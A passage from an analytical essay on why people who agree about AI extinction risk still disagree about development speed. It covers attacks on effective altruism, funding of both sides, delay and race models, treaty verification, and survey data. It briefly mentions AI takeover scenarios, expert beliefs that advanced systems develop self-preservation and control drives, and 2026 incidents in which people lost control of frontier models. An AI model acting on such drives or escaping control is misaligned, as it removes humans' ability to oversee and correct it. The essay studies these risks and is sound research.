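After Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for pacing, the Trump administration and its allies attacked effective altruism. By 15 September, a War Department account had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian", and that David Sacks attacked a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose rules, he said, would handicap the United States. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused effective altruists of trying to "strong arm" the military.

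A post of 16 September showed Trump with a raised fist and said that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". This wording is less well attested than the earlier slogan, because its source is *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026), a student newspaper article that also wrongly calls Andreessen a founder of e/acc. The posts were part of an organised effort, which *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes as casting effective altruists as the enemy. A week later, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Trump's allies were trying to make Amodei the face of "doomerism". Scribner notes that Amodei has never identified himself as an effective altruist.

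Most of this was about who is giving the warnings, and it gives little idea of how likely the officials themselves think extinction is. Trump did call the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. The motives Forlini describes are worries about losing ground to China and about a fall in the stock market, and neither worry depends on the risk being small.

The attacks didn't persuade most Americans that the danger is imaginary. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. She writes that anti-AI sentiment seems to have grown since the campaign began. The warnings also got heavy news coverage in the same weeks, so the poll can't show whether the campaign backfired or just failed to stop a rise that had other causes.

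The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped launch effective altruism, defended it in October in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*. Singer (2026) says a memo circulating in the White House accused the movement of "putting shrimp over families". He replied that its supporters have helped direct $1.4 billion to charities expected to save over 340,000 lives. That is a good answer to the charge that effective altruists don't care about people, but it doesn't show whether they are right about AI.

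### Who pays for each side

Money from the AI industry supports much of the opposition to AI safety. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) sorts over 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". Use of all nine spiked right after Coxon's resignation. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, to a16z, to industry-affiliated political groups such as Leading the Future, or to *All-In*, a podcast popular with technology investors. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) also connects the podcast with the president's "accelerationist AI doctrine".

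Johnston found the tweets by searching for the attacks, so his figures can't show whether the other side campaigns less. His publisher, Model Republic, also has ties to the Midas Project, a group that campaigns against AI companies' practices. Johnston acknowledges that AI safety has many well-funded groups too, and that some of the heaviest posters had no known link to the industry. People who simply disagreed with Coxon would probably also have posted similar things soon after a big news story, so the timing is weak evidence of coordination.

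Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November, offers better evidence of undisclosed payment. It concludes that for more than a year over 80 influencers were probably paid to share articles that favoured the AI industry. Most of the posts didn't mention a sponsor. One that did identified it as Build American AI, a group connected to Andreessen and to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI's chief executive had endorsed pacing in September, so the company's leaders have links to both sides.

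Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers" and others defended selling advanced chips to China. Holding both positions is awkward for anyone who wants to develop AI quickly mainly to stay ahead of China. Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, but the sales also earn Nvidia money.

The safety side has large donors too. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has spent heavily on AI safety for years. Scribner cites reports that it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Mathur mentions Jaan Tallinn, who supports effective altruist causes and could make billions from his stake in Anthropic. Tallinn says he invests because he is terrified that AI will kill everyone.

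### What ordinary accelerationists believe

No representative survey of accelerationists appears to exist. E/acc has no membership list, and many people who want faster AI have never used the name. The manifestos and posts show what prominent accelerationists argue, but not how common each view is. One can't infer from the founding e/acc document that the typical accelerationist would welcome replacement by machines, or from Andreessen's essays that she thinks the risk is zero. She may just want better medicine and assume that engineers will deal with dangers as they arise.

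The closest evidence is about other groups. In UCL's survey, researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, but they weren't asked how likely they thought extinction was. Critch's guesses are about AI professionals in general, most of whom wouldn't call themselves accelerationists.

Extreme slogans attract attention online, so provocative views may look more common than they are. But some people may keep such views to themselves, which would make them look less common. Hendrycks gives the example of Michael Druggan, an xAI employee who expressed accelerationist opinions on X and soon afterwards announced that he no longer worked there because of what he had posted.

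## Can people agree on the risk and still disagree about speed?

Two people can both put the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at 20%, reason correctly, and still disagree about whether to delay it by a year. Their p(doom) is the risk of going ahead, but the best date also depends on how much a delay would reduce that risk and what people would lose by waiting.

### What a year of delay has to buy

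Suppose superintelligence is ready, and its developers must choose between launching it now and launching it in a year. It will either kill everyone or stop people dying of disease and old age. Let p be the risk that launching now kills everyone, and let d be the share of people who will die during that year but would have been saved by a safe launch now.

In a population of N, launching now leaves (1 − p)N people alive on average. If a year of safety work cuts the risk by Δ, launching later leaves (1 − d)(1 − p + Δ)N. Waiting saves more people when

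Δ > d(1 − p) ÷ (1 − d).

Since d is less than 1%, the last division barely changes the result. So a year's delay is worth it for people now alive if it cuts the risk by more than about d(1 − p).

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year. If safe superintelligence would have saved all 60 million, d is about 0.73%. With p at 20%, the threshold is 0.73% × 0.8, or about 0.6 percentage points.

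The same calculation, done in lives, shows how two people who both put the risk of extinction at 20% can disagree about speed. A year's delay would lose 48 million lives on average rather than 60 million, because there is a 20% chance that the launch would have killed those people anyway. A year of safety work would save 82 million lives on average if it cut the risk by one percentage point, but only 16 million if it cut the risk by 0.2 points. So someone who expects the larger cut should wait, while someone who expects the smaller one should launch.

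Changing p has less effect on the threshold than one might expect:

| Risk of launching now | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.72 points |
| 5% | 0.70 points |
| 20% | 0.59 points |
| 50% | 0.37 points |
| 90% | 0.07 points |

A low estimate of the risk matters mainly because it limits how much safety work can achieve. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% should never wait on these terms, because no amount of work could cut it by 0.7 points. Above that level, a person who sees more risk can have less reason to wait. Someone who puts the risk at 50% but thinks another year would cut it by only 0.1 points should prefer launching now to launching next year, while someone who puts it at 5% and expects a year to cut it by a full point should prefer to wait.

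The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that safe superintelligence would save everyone who would otherwise die. If it would save only half of them, the threshold halves. A lag between the launch and the cures makes less difference, because postponing the launch postpones the cures too. The model also treats every bad outcome as everyone dying, though people might survive, permanently disempowered, in comfort or in misery. And it compares only two launch dates, so the man who says 50% might prefer that nobody ever launched.

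Two assumptions matter most. One is that only people now alive count, and dropping it can change the threshold by a factor of a thousand. The other is that nobody else will launch during the wait, and dropping that can make a delay useless or even harmful.

### How much safety does a year buy?

Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how much the size of that reduction matters, using a scenario built on the AI Futures Project's judgements. In this scenario, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to get from automating software engineering to beating top human experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control during that time. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual rate,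 would cut that chance to 40%.

Three people could all accept the 75% risk at full speed and still disagree about the pause, because they expect different results from research. The first expects research to be as productive as Gan's scenario assumes, so the pause would lower the risk by 35 points. The second expects it to be half as productive, and Gan's formula then gives a risk of about 57% after the pause, a drop of 18 points. The third expects research to achieve nothing, so the risk would rise slightly, to 76%, because the existing models stay dangerous during the pause. If losing control would mean that everyone dies, a pause has to lower a 75% risk by about 0.2 points to be worthwhile for people now alive, so the first two people should wait and the third should not.

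The risk depends on how developers use the time, too. Gan also analyzes a policy in which a company puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, then develops AI at the original pace while giving all its spare computing power to safety. This leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, even with research only 69% as productive as in the main scenario. The policy delays AI by 12 months, the same as the pause that leaves a 40% risk, but customers get no service until the 30 months are over.

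These percentages follow from the AI Futures Project's guesses and are not evidence that the guesses are right. The scenario also assumes that what researchers learn from weak models will protect people from much stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares deny this, so they could accept the 75% as a minimum and still expect a one-year pause to achieve very little. They would ask for a much longer halt, so doubts about safety research can push people towards either extreme.

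### Counting people who don't exist yet

Suppose someone values humanity's future at a thousand times the lives of everyone now alive. For her, extinction is about a thousand times worse than before, while a year of ordinary deaths is no worse. At 20% risk, the reduction that would justify a year's delay falls from 0.6 percentage points to about 0.0006. The man who expected a year's delay to cut the risk by only 0.2 points would want to wait if he shared her values, because 0.2 points is more than 300 times the reduction he would need.

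Bostrom (2003) concluded in *Astronomical Waste* that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by over 10 million years. He estimated that if each of the 10<sup>13</sup> stars in our supercluster could support 10<sup>10</sup> people, every second of delay would forfeit more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay would lose only a tiny fraction of all potential lives, whereas extinction would lose them all.

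In the same paper Bostrom considered the "person-affecting" view that we owe nothing to people who might never exist. He argued that if anyone alive today could live long enough to enjoy such a future, people with this view would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. So by 2003 he had described both sides of the present dispute about speed, which disagreed about whether to count people who might never exist.

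The threshold of 0.0006 points is probably too low even for a committed longtermist, though, because something else might wipe out humanity during the wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) includes this danger. In Bostrom's summary of the model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the rate of extinction risk from other dangers. For a longtermist, d becomes roughly the yearly chance of an extinction that safe superintelligence would have prevented.

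Toby Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and nuclear war add up to about 0.03% a year. If the risk from AI is 20%, that puts the threshold at about 0.03 points, which is roughly fifty times 0.0006 but a twentieth of the threshold for someone who counts only people now alive. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and noted that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

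### Is superintelligence more like surgery or Russian roulette?

In 2026 Bostrom returned to the person-affecting view and worked out its consequences. He compares launching superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cut their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old and kept it there, they would have about 1,400 years left. If p is the risk that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any risk below 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the risk would have to be below 33%.

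That comparison is between launching now and never launching. Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research cuts the risk by a fixed proportion each year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best waiting times:

| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
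| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

People who start from a 20% risk should wait between no time and more than two and a half years, depending on how fast they think safety work progresses. For them, the longest waits come with fairly fast progress, because waiting achieves little if progress is very slow, and the work is soon finished if it is very fast.

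People's preferences about their own lives also change the answer. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom calculates that the best wait before launch is 8.1 months. If people value each year of life 3% less than the year before, the best wait grows to 2.6 years, because centuries of extra life count for less. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, the best wait drops to zero.

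One of Bostrom's assumptions overstates how many people would die during a short delay. He turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of one in forty, or 2.5% a year. The real rate is 0.73%, less than a third of that, because most people alive today are young or middle-aged and few of them will die soon. At a starting risk of 20%, his assumption raises the threshold for waiting from 0.6 percentage points a year to about 1.9. With the real death rate, his formula gives a wait of nearly 12 years instead of 8.1 months. That is too long, since people would grow older and die at a higher rate during the wait, but his other assumptions probably imply a wait of several years.

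Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should quickly build the first system capable of superintelligence, then pause for some months or a few years before full use. He expects safety research to go fastest just after that system exists, when researchers can study the real thing. Someone who wants to slow down today may therefore agree with him about the risk and even about the total length of the delay, but think, as Amodei does, that today's models are already good enough to learn from.

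The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a gamble and less time to wait for better odds, so Bostrom thinks they should generally prefer an earlier launch. A healthy 25-year-old and her grandmother could agree on every fact about AI and still want different dates, whether each is thinking of herself or of the other.

Readers' main objection to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* was that it leaves out future people. In the LessWrong discussion, Jan Kulveit pointed out that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a count of healthy years omits these wishes. Another reader replied that people don't act as if they care much about the distant future, since they have fewer children and keep burning fossil fuels. Both can be right, because someone may care too little about the future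 to give up cheap petrol and still be horrified by the idea of human extinction. Even a small concern for the future matters, because valuing humanity's whole future only as much as the people now alive halves a person's threshold.

Other readers doubted that the choice is between superintelligence and death. Medicine might slow ageing without superintelligence, and then fewer people would die during a delay. A launch could also lead to something worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out such outcomes, and including them would strengthen the case for waiting if safety work made them less likely. Bostrom agreed that progress against ageing would justify a longer delay. He also said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and was working out what follows from one part of a more complicated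 morality.

In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls arguing for acceleration "abhorrent" in the present circumstances, and adds that he is 58 and fears an AI apocalypse could kill him before he is 65. His reaction shows that a person can apply the person-affecting view to himself and still want to go slower, if he thinks the danger is large and waiting would reduce it.

### Growth, longer lives and the risk worth taking

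Economists have asked a similar question about wealth. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In the working-paper version of the model, Jones (2023) supposes that AI makes consumption grow at a rate g while it runs, but also brings a chance δ of extinction each year. Society should keep AI running until

v(c) = g ÷ δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in a year. In the United States a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000, so v is about 6.

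If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction each year, g ÷ δ is 10. This is more than v, which starts at 6, so society should start. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less need for extra money, so v rises, and society should stop when v reaches 10. If the yearly risk is 2% instead, g ÷ δ is only 5, which is below v from the outset, so society should never start.

How soon v reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing can't rise above a certain level, no matter how rich people get.

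Jones also considers a one-off gamble in which people adopt AI and either die immediately or get 10% growth from then on. He works out the largest risk worth taking if life expectancy stays at 100 years, and the largest if AI doubles it to 200.

| γ | Years to run AI at 1% yearly risk | Total risk over those years | Largest one-off risk, same lifespan | Largest one-off risk, doubled lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
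| 1 (1.01 for the one-off risks) | 40 | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In the first row, people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. When γ is 2, they stop once consumption has risen by 57%.

The table shows another reason people who agree on a 20% risk can disagree about speed. At those odds, people with γ near 1 should take a one-off gamble for growth alone, while people with γ at 2 or 3 should refuse it for growth but accept it if AI would double their lifespan. The ceiling on the value of extra money doesn't apply in the same way to extra life, because a lower chance of dying from disease directly offsets a higher chance of dying from AI. So people who think of AI mainly as a source of wealth have reason to be far more cautious than people who expect it to cure ageing, even if both groups see the same risk.

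Jones's most surprising result seems to contradict Bostrom's early paper. When Jones gives the future much more weight and AI doubles lifespans, the largest acceptable risk rises to about 91% in a version with unlimited wealth, because all future generations would live longer too. But his model offers only a choice between using AI at the given risk and never using it. If safer AI were possible in thirty years, nearly all of those generations would still live longer, so someone who valued them would wait.

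Jones acknowledges that he leaves out safety research and delay. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added pauses to the model and, after correcting an error in his code, found that some were worthwhile. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is worse, so they would accept less risk than his table suggests.

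### When someone else is building it too

In all these models, a single decision-maker sets the date. When there are two developers, both can fear the outcome and prefer to slow down together, but each may still continue because it expects the other to. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist and game theorist Vincent Conitzer analyses such a choice about whether to start recursive self-improvement.

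In his model, a developer who goes ahead gains a benefit of 1 but causes an expected damage r to both developers. This r is the probability of disaster multiplied by how bad it would be. If the probability is 20%, r is 0.75 for someone who thinks the harm from disaster would be 3.75 times as large as the benefit, and 1.5 for someone who thinks it would be 7.5 times as large.

Suppose that r is 1.5 and that a second developer adds no further danger, perhaps because self-improving AI is either deadly or safe no matter who builds it. Each cell shows A's payoff first, then B's.

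| | B continues | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| A continues | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −1.5 |
| A stops | −1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If A expects B to continue, A faces the danger either way. Continuing gives A −0.5 (the benefit of 1 minus the damage of 1.5) and stopping gives −1.5, so A continues. If A expects B to stop, A gets −0.5 by continuing and 0 by stopping, so A stops. B reasons the same way. Both would rather stop together, but neither has a reason to stop if it expects the other to continue.

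If B will stop with probability q, the same numbers give A an average loss of 1.5 × (1 − q) from stopping and 0.5 from continuing. Stopping is therefore better when q is above two-thirds, or above 1 ÷ r for any r greater than 1. A developer who thinks the expected damage is 10 should stop even if the chance that its rival will stop is only slightly above 10%. Fear of the outcome therefore favours slowing down, but two developers with the same fear can act differently if one trusts its rival more.

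Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and if one is going to light them anyway, the other may as well enjoy some too. He finds it odd that they would ever start, and suggests they got used to it when the candles were small. AI companies similarly got used to pushing ahead when their models were much less dangerous.

People often call the AI race a Prisoner's Dilemma, which is a different game. Conitzer's model becomes one when r is 0.75 and the dangers add up if both developers continue. Each developer then does better by continuing, whatever the other does. A gets 0.25 instead of 0 if B stops, and −0.5 instead of −0.75 if B continues. So both continue and get −0.5, though they would each get 0 if both stopped. If the dangers still add up but r is only 0.25, both are right to continue, and if r is 1.5, each should stop whatever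 the other does. Conitzer thinks the way dangers actually combine is probably somewhere between his two versions.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion about two states. They fix the risk of catastrophe at 15% if a state that raced wins, and vary only how bad the states consider a catastrophe compared with how good they consider a safe win. In their model, two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty both race if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, both pause whatever the other does. In between, each pauses only if it expects the other to.

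Roussel and colleagues think that governments' fear of losing control is rising, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence is mostly from 2023 to 2025, and President Trump's dismissal of pacing in September 2026 suggests the opposite. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a ban on superintelligence. The arithmetic doesn't depend on either point.

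Fear can also make a developer speed up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that developers most worried about both extinction and a rival's weaker safeguards have the strongest incentive to race. If a company thinks its own system would carry a 20% risk of extinction and its rival's 40%, it would expect finishing first to cut the risk by 20 percentage points, far more than most people would expect from a year of research. Each company can believe this about the other, though at most one can be right. If both hurry and neglect safety, they may also raise the 20% risk.

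### What verification would change

In Conitzer's candle game, neither developer wants to cheat on an agreement to stop. Each only wants to know that the other has stopped, so reliable inspection could be enough on its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a developer gains 0.25 by secretly continuing after its rival stops. Inspection would help only if cheating also brought a penalty of more than 0.25, or if the rival could find out and respond before the cheater gained anything. Any argument that a treaty can't work therefore depends on which game the developers are playing.

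Computing power would be the easiest thing for inspectors to check. Bostrom imagines the United States and China suspending large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres are idle. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) points out that fear of nuclear war led states to accept inspections under nuclear treaties, which gave an international body unprecedented control. But researchers could still find better methods and data under a cap on training, so someone who thinks these will soon matter more than chips will expect less from inspections.

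Verification also carries risks. Bostrom warns that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism, and that a weaker one could drive work into secret programmes or less cooperative countries. Like Kokotajlo, he also worries about the chips that would pile up during a pause. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes. An agreement that failed in one of these ways could leave people worse off than no agreement, even if a perfect one would be far better.

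States would also need a way to withdraw. Finke suggests allowing this in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest large data centre took to build. This would give the others time to react if an outsider began to catch up. A country with a short lead might still hesitate. Gan calculates that a regulator can cap the monthly risk at about 5% and delay AI by no more than a year only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as in his main scenario.

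It may be hardest to verify that the danger has passed. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and found none that sets conditions for ending altogether once it has achieved its purpose. He proposes a fixed period of limits, during which a new organisation works out what would make further development safe. Conitzer took part in a smaller attempt in October 2026, when a working group tried to list the conditions for starting recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure the resulting AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks they differed so widely because the members were imagining different futures.

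## Do people who fear extinction more want slower development?

AI experts who take catastrophic risks more seriously seem to want AGI later, but the correlation is probably modest. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and they worry about jobs as well as human survival. Very few surveys measure the same people's views on both risk and pace, and none shows which view came first.

### Is AI a tool or an agent?

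The most direct evidence comes from Severin Field, who wrote *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* during an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. The survey defined AGI as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

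Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers tended to fall into two patterns. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people overstate catastrophic risks, and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

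These two groups overlap. Some 43% of respondents agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Because these shares add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both.

Field also asked when we should build AGI.

| Answer | Everyone | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
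| As fast as possible | 23% | 23% | 36% | 0% |
| Soon, but not as fast as possible | 28% | 28% | 29% | 25% |
| Eventually, but not soon | 42% | 40% | 29% | 75% |
| Never | 7% | 9% | 7% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 86 answers, including 14 from industry and 8 from safety researchers. So the 36% in industry who wanted AGI as fast as possible were five people, and the 75% of safety researchers who said "eventually" were six. No safety researcher chose "as fast as possible" or "never".

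Field writes that preferred timing correlated strongly with how seriously people took the risk. The paper's appendix gives the correlation of preferred timing with only two of the nine statements. A correlation of 0 means that two answers have no straight-line relationship, and 1 means that they rise together perfectly. The correlation was 0.09 for "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" and −0.04 for a statement about the welfare of AIs, and chance could easily explain both. People who thought AGI was far away seem to have been hardly more eager for it than anyone else.

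The largest correlation between any two beliefs in the appendix is 0.33. If the correlation between perceived risk and preferred timing is about that size, differences in perceived risk would account for about a tenth of the variation in when people want AGI (0.33² = 0.11). The sample is also small, so a measured correlation of 0.33 would be compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5.

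The statement that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI got an average score of 3.4 out of 5 from people who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 from people who said they never wanted it. We would expect this kind of difference if beliefs about control affect preferences about speed, but the second group had only about six people.

Recruitment may have strengthened the correlation a little. Most of the safety researchers came from the same fellowship as Field, and people who choose such a fellowship are likely to be both worried and cautious. But judging by the group averages, including them would add only about 0.06 to the correlation between wanting AGI sooner and thinking that people overstate the risks. The views of the 90% who didn't respond are a bigger unknown.

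### Would sceptics worry more if they knew more?

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal. Respondents who knew the idea better were less inclined to think that others overstate the risks (a correlation of −0.23). Of those with a fairly good knowledge of scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

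But the causation could be reversed, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it. Familiarity with the alignment problem, the best known of the safety ideas, correlated only weakly (−0.10) with the belief that people overstate the risks.

As part of a small experiment in the survey, each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings: an explanation of alignment by Stuart Russell, a dramatic account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an older essay about dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy. The fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four texts had similar effects.

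The result is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics only lack information. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, and with groups that small it is usually possible to detect only large effects. Five minutes of reading is also too little to learn a field.

### How fast did researchers want AI to go?

AI Impacts put a question about pace to 675 of the researchers in its 2023 survey. It asked them which worldwide speed of AI development, over the following five years, would leave them "most optimistic for humanity's future". AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the answers:

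| Preferred rate | Share |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Much faster | 15.6% |

About 38% of the researchers wanted faster progress and 35% wanted slower progress. With 675 answers, a gap of less than four percentage points could easily be chance, so these results don't establish that researchers preferred faster progress. Few wanted a drastic change in either direction, although three times as many chose "much faster" as "much slower".

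Respondents to the AI Impacts question had to assume that any change in speed "affects all projects equally". This removes the worry that a rival would carry on, so the answers are a better guide to what researchers would like than to what they would advise one country or company to do. The two can differ a lot. Finke notes that at the World Economic Forum in 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. They would presumably have answered "slower" to the AI Impacts question, while their companies kept competing.

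The summary of results doesn't compare people's preferred pace with their estimates of extinction risk. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the totals can be used to work out a minimum for how many researchers saw a substantial risk and still did not want slower progress. Grace and colleagues report that 47% of those who received the general question gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, while 35% of researchers wanted slower progress. Even if everyone who wanted slower progress had given at least 10%, that would leave 12% of researchers who gave at least 10% but did not want to slow down, about a quarter of all who gave that estimate.

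The gap is wider for safety research. About 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritize it more, so at least half of that group did not want slower progress. Wanting more safety research therefore doesn't reliably indicate that someone wants slower development.

These limits don't show how closely fear is related to wanting slower progress. Anywhere from none to all of the 35% who wanted slower progress could have been among the most worried. Anyone could check, because AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, and in December 2024 its blog announced a reanalysis with open-source code. Nearly all the survey's respondents also estimated the chance of an extremely bad outcome. With 675 people, the correlation could be estimated to within about 0.08 either way, far more precisely than in Field's survey.

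By November 2026, according to Sandle, more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Support for slowing down may well have risen from 35% in 2023, but the two results are not directly comparable because the 2023 question had no option to stop and asked about all AI progress, not only the frontier.

The meaning of "slower" has also changed. Suppose a researcher was content with the speed of AI progress in 2023 and still prefers that speed. She would have answered "current speed" then. If she thinks progress has since become much faster, she would answer "slower" now, even though her fear of extinction hasn't changed.

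### A threshold people set for themselves

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed national security practitioners. Its *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% of them put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for pushing to maintain US leadership in AI.

This compares each person's estimate of the risk with the highest risk they would accept. Someone who estimates a 2% risk but would accept only 1% is over their limit, while someone who estimates 20% but would accept 30% is under theirs. A survey that measured only p(doom) would rank the second person as more worried, although the first has more reason to want slower development.

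If the threshold meant the most risk they would accept, most of these practitioners thought the United States had reached or passed that limit. That doesn't mean they wanted a slowdown, since they might have preferred to make AI safer while developing it at the same speed. "Catastrophe" also covers far more than extinction. The survey closed before the 2026 incidents in which people lost control of frontier models, and Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the report's lead author, is sure that these would have influenced the results.

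### Is the public afraid of extinction or unemployment?

Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (October 2026) reports on a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation. In it, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

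So the poll can't show whether fear of losing control or fear of losing jobs made people say "too fast". At least six in ten must have considered both highly important. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the reporters he worried most about AI taking jobs, including his own. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, a film in which machines try to wipe out humanity.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were also concerned about jobs but optimistic about scientific advances. Harm to people falls far short of human extinction, so this poll doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either.

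Older polls asked about extinction more directly. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and report that about 60% supported a six-month pause. If both figures held for the same population, at least 17% of people supported a pause without being even somewhat concerned about extinction. They must have had other reasons, such as worries about jobs or misinformation, or a general dislike of rapid change.

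By October 2025 more people said they expected AI to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in which 53% thought this somewhat or very likely. If they meant it literally, that share is surprisingly high and hard to reconcile with the public's preference for slowing AI down rather than stopping it. The question, as reported, set no deadline, so people may have been thinking of the distant future. Many may also have answered without having a settled belief.

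Wording makes a large difference to poll results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% of voters in July 2023 agreed with the one-sentence statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. In the other poll that year, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about extinction. It is easy to agree that a danger deserves priority, particularly when it is listed beside pandemics and nuclear war.

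Support for safety rules is also a poor measure of preferred speed. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed off switch for AI. The institute favours regulation, which may have influenced its choice of questions. But even if the result is accurate, it doesn't show how fast voters want AI to develop, because someone who wants AI as fast as possible can still want to be able to turn it off.

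### What could produce the correlation?

If people who fear extinction more do want slower development, the obvious explanation is that they judge how dangerous AI is, then decide how fast it should go. This fits the experts in Field's survey who doubted that we can always turn an AI off and wanted to wait. It would also fit a weak correlation, because the best time to launch depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk, as well as on how large the risk is.

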